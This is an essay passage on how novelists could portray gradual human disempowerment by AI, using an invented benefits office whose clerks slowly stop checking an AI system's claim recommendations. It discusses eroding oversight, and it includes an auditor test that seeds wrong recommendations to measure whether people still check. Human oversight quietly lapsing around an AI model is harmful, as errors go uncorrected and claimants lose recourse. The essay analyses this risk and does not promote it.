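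But the oil story depends on a secret, and AI companies have announced much of the danger themselves. Chatonsky mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while his company raced ahead. A journalist who found a hidden memo saying the same thing would have nothing new to report. An executive who sincerely fears what he is building, and builds it because he trusts his rivals even less, is a better role for an actor than the lobbyist who does woodworking, although such an executive may also be flattering himself or advertising. Companies' public warnings mostly concern rogue models and weapons, so a dramatist could still look for secrets about what automation does to a workplace.

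The companies don't make all the decisions either. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. Somebody opens it, and other people decide whether to walk through. A story about AI needs a scene for each decision, perhaps one in a laboratory and one in a town hall.

Someone writing about gradual disempowerment should have less trouble than a climate novelist finding a main character, a setting and people to blame. But it will be harder to convince readers that anything bad has happened, whereas most readers accept at once that a flood is bad.

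### Fifteen years in a benefits office

An invented example shows how far the techniques of climate fiction can help. A town's benefits office employs thirty people and handles 10,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system that recommends whether to pay each claim. For the first five years, staff check every recommendation against the file. For the next five, they sign the recommendations, usually without opening the file. In the five years after that, the supplier replaces the system with a more capable one, and when a claimant asks why she was refused, nobody in the office can tell her. Over the same fifteen years, the average wait falls from six weeks to two days, and most people in the town think the office has improved.

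A story can show a gradual loss through a character who remembers what came before. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, about one of the original thirty will still be there after fifteen years. That person, Denise, remembers accepting a form three weeks late because the claimant's husband had just died. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of discretion is part of what keeps governments tied to human needs, since officials can use their judgement when they apply rigid rules. Denise's memory shows readers that the office once had this discretion, which her younger colleagues don't miss because they have never seen anyone bend a rule.

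But Denise's memory is selective. She has forgotten the young man whose form was two days late and whom she turned away because he was rude. She also rarely thinks about the six-week wait, which was worse for the claimants than for her. A reader who has only her account will think the old office was kinder than it was.

A novel could show gradual disempowerment through the minutes of meetings at a benefits office. In year four, the manager proposes dropping the second signature on small claims, which will save nine hours a week, and everyone agrees. In year seven, the office raises the limit for a small claim. In year eleven, it cancels the training course on benefit rules because only one person has signed up. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar decline in training, since people have less reason to learn a task they expect a machine to take over. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual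 disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that visible crises draw attention away from slow losses. A novelist could show this by giving four pages of the minutes to a backlog of claims and two lines to the signature.

Each step in the minutes has a date and a sensible reason, so readers can see how decent people got there. But minutes only cover what people decide in meetings, and nobody would put the most important change on an agenda. It happens at somebody's desk on a busy afternoon, when she signs a claim without opening the file and nothing goes wrong.

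A story about gradual disempowerment can give a slow change a date by showing the last decision a person overturned, as the last winter when Lake Carnegie froze does for climate change. In March of year nine, a clerk restores the payments of a man whom the system has confused with his dead father. After that, no one in the office overturns anything. Readers can feel the change without knowing how the system works. The staff don't notice it at the time, since nobody can know that a correction will be the last.

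The date makes a long decline look sudden, as the lake chart did, but unlike a frozen lake, it is also ambiguous. Suppose the system gets 800 claims wrong in the first year and staff catch half of them, so they overturn 400. By year eight they overturn only 40. The system may have improved, so that it makes just 80 mistakes and staff still catch half. Or it may still make 800 mistakes, and staff have mostly stopped checking and catch one in twenty. The office's records would be identical in either case.

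An auditor could tell them apart by adding a hundred deliberately wrong recommendations to the pile and counting how many the clerks sign. The office is unlikely to get anything closer to a thermometer. The test would also make a tense chapter, because readers would know about it and the clerks wouldn't.

A thriller writer could start with the supplier and make it the antagonist. Its managers know that the new system can't give reasons for its decisions, but the sales team leaves this out of the presentation. When a councillor asks about appeals, the company offers an explanation service at extra cost, and the council declines it. This version gives readers someone to be angry with. It also shows who makes money from the contract and who might have written a better one, which Denise may never have known.

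But it suggests that exposing the supplier would solve the problem. If the supplier went bankrupt, the council would probably buy from a competitor, because none of its own staff can do the work by year fifteen. It also makes the clerks victims of a fraud, though most of them were glad to have the system. And the supplier may be a small local firm that rents its model from one of the big laboratories, whose executives have never heard of the town.

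A novelist could use one technique to correct another. If Denise sometimes took the minutes, she might look through the old ones to find out who removed the second signature, and see that the manager had been passing on a suggestion of Denise's. She had made it to save her colleagues nine hours a week, and no one had objected.
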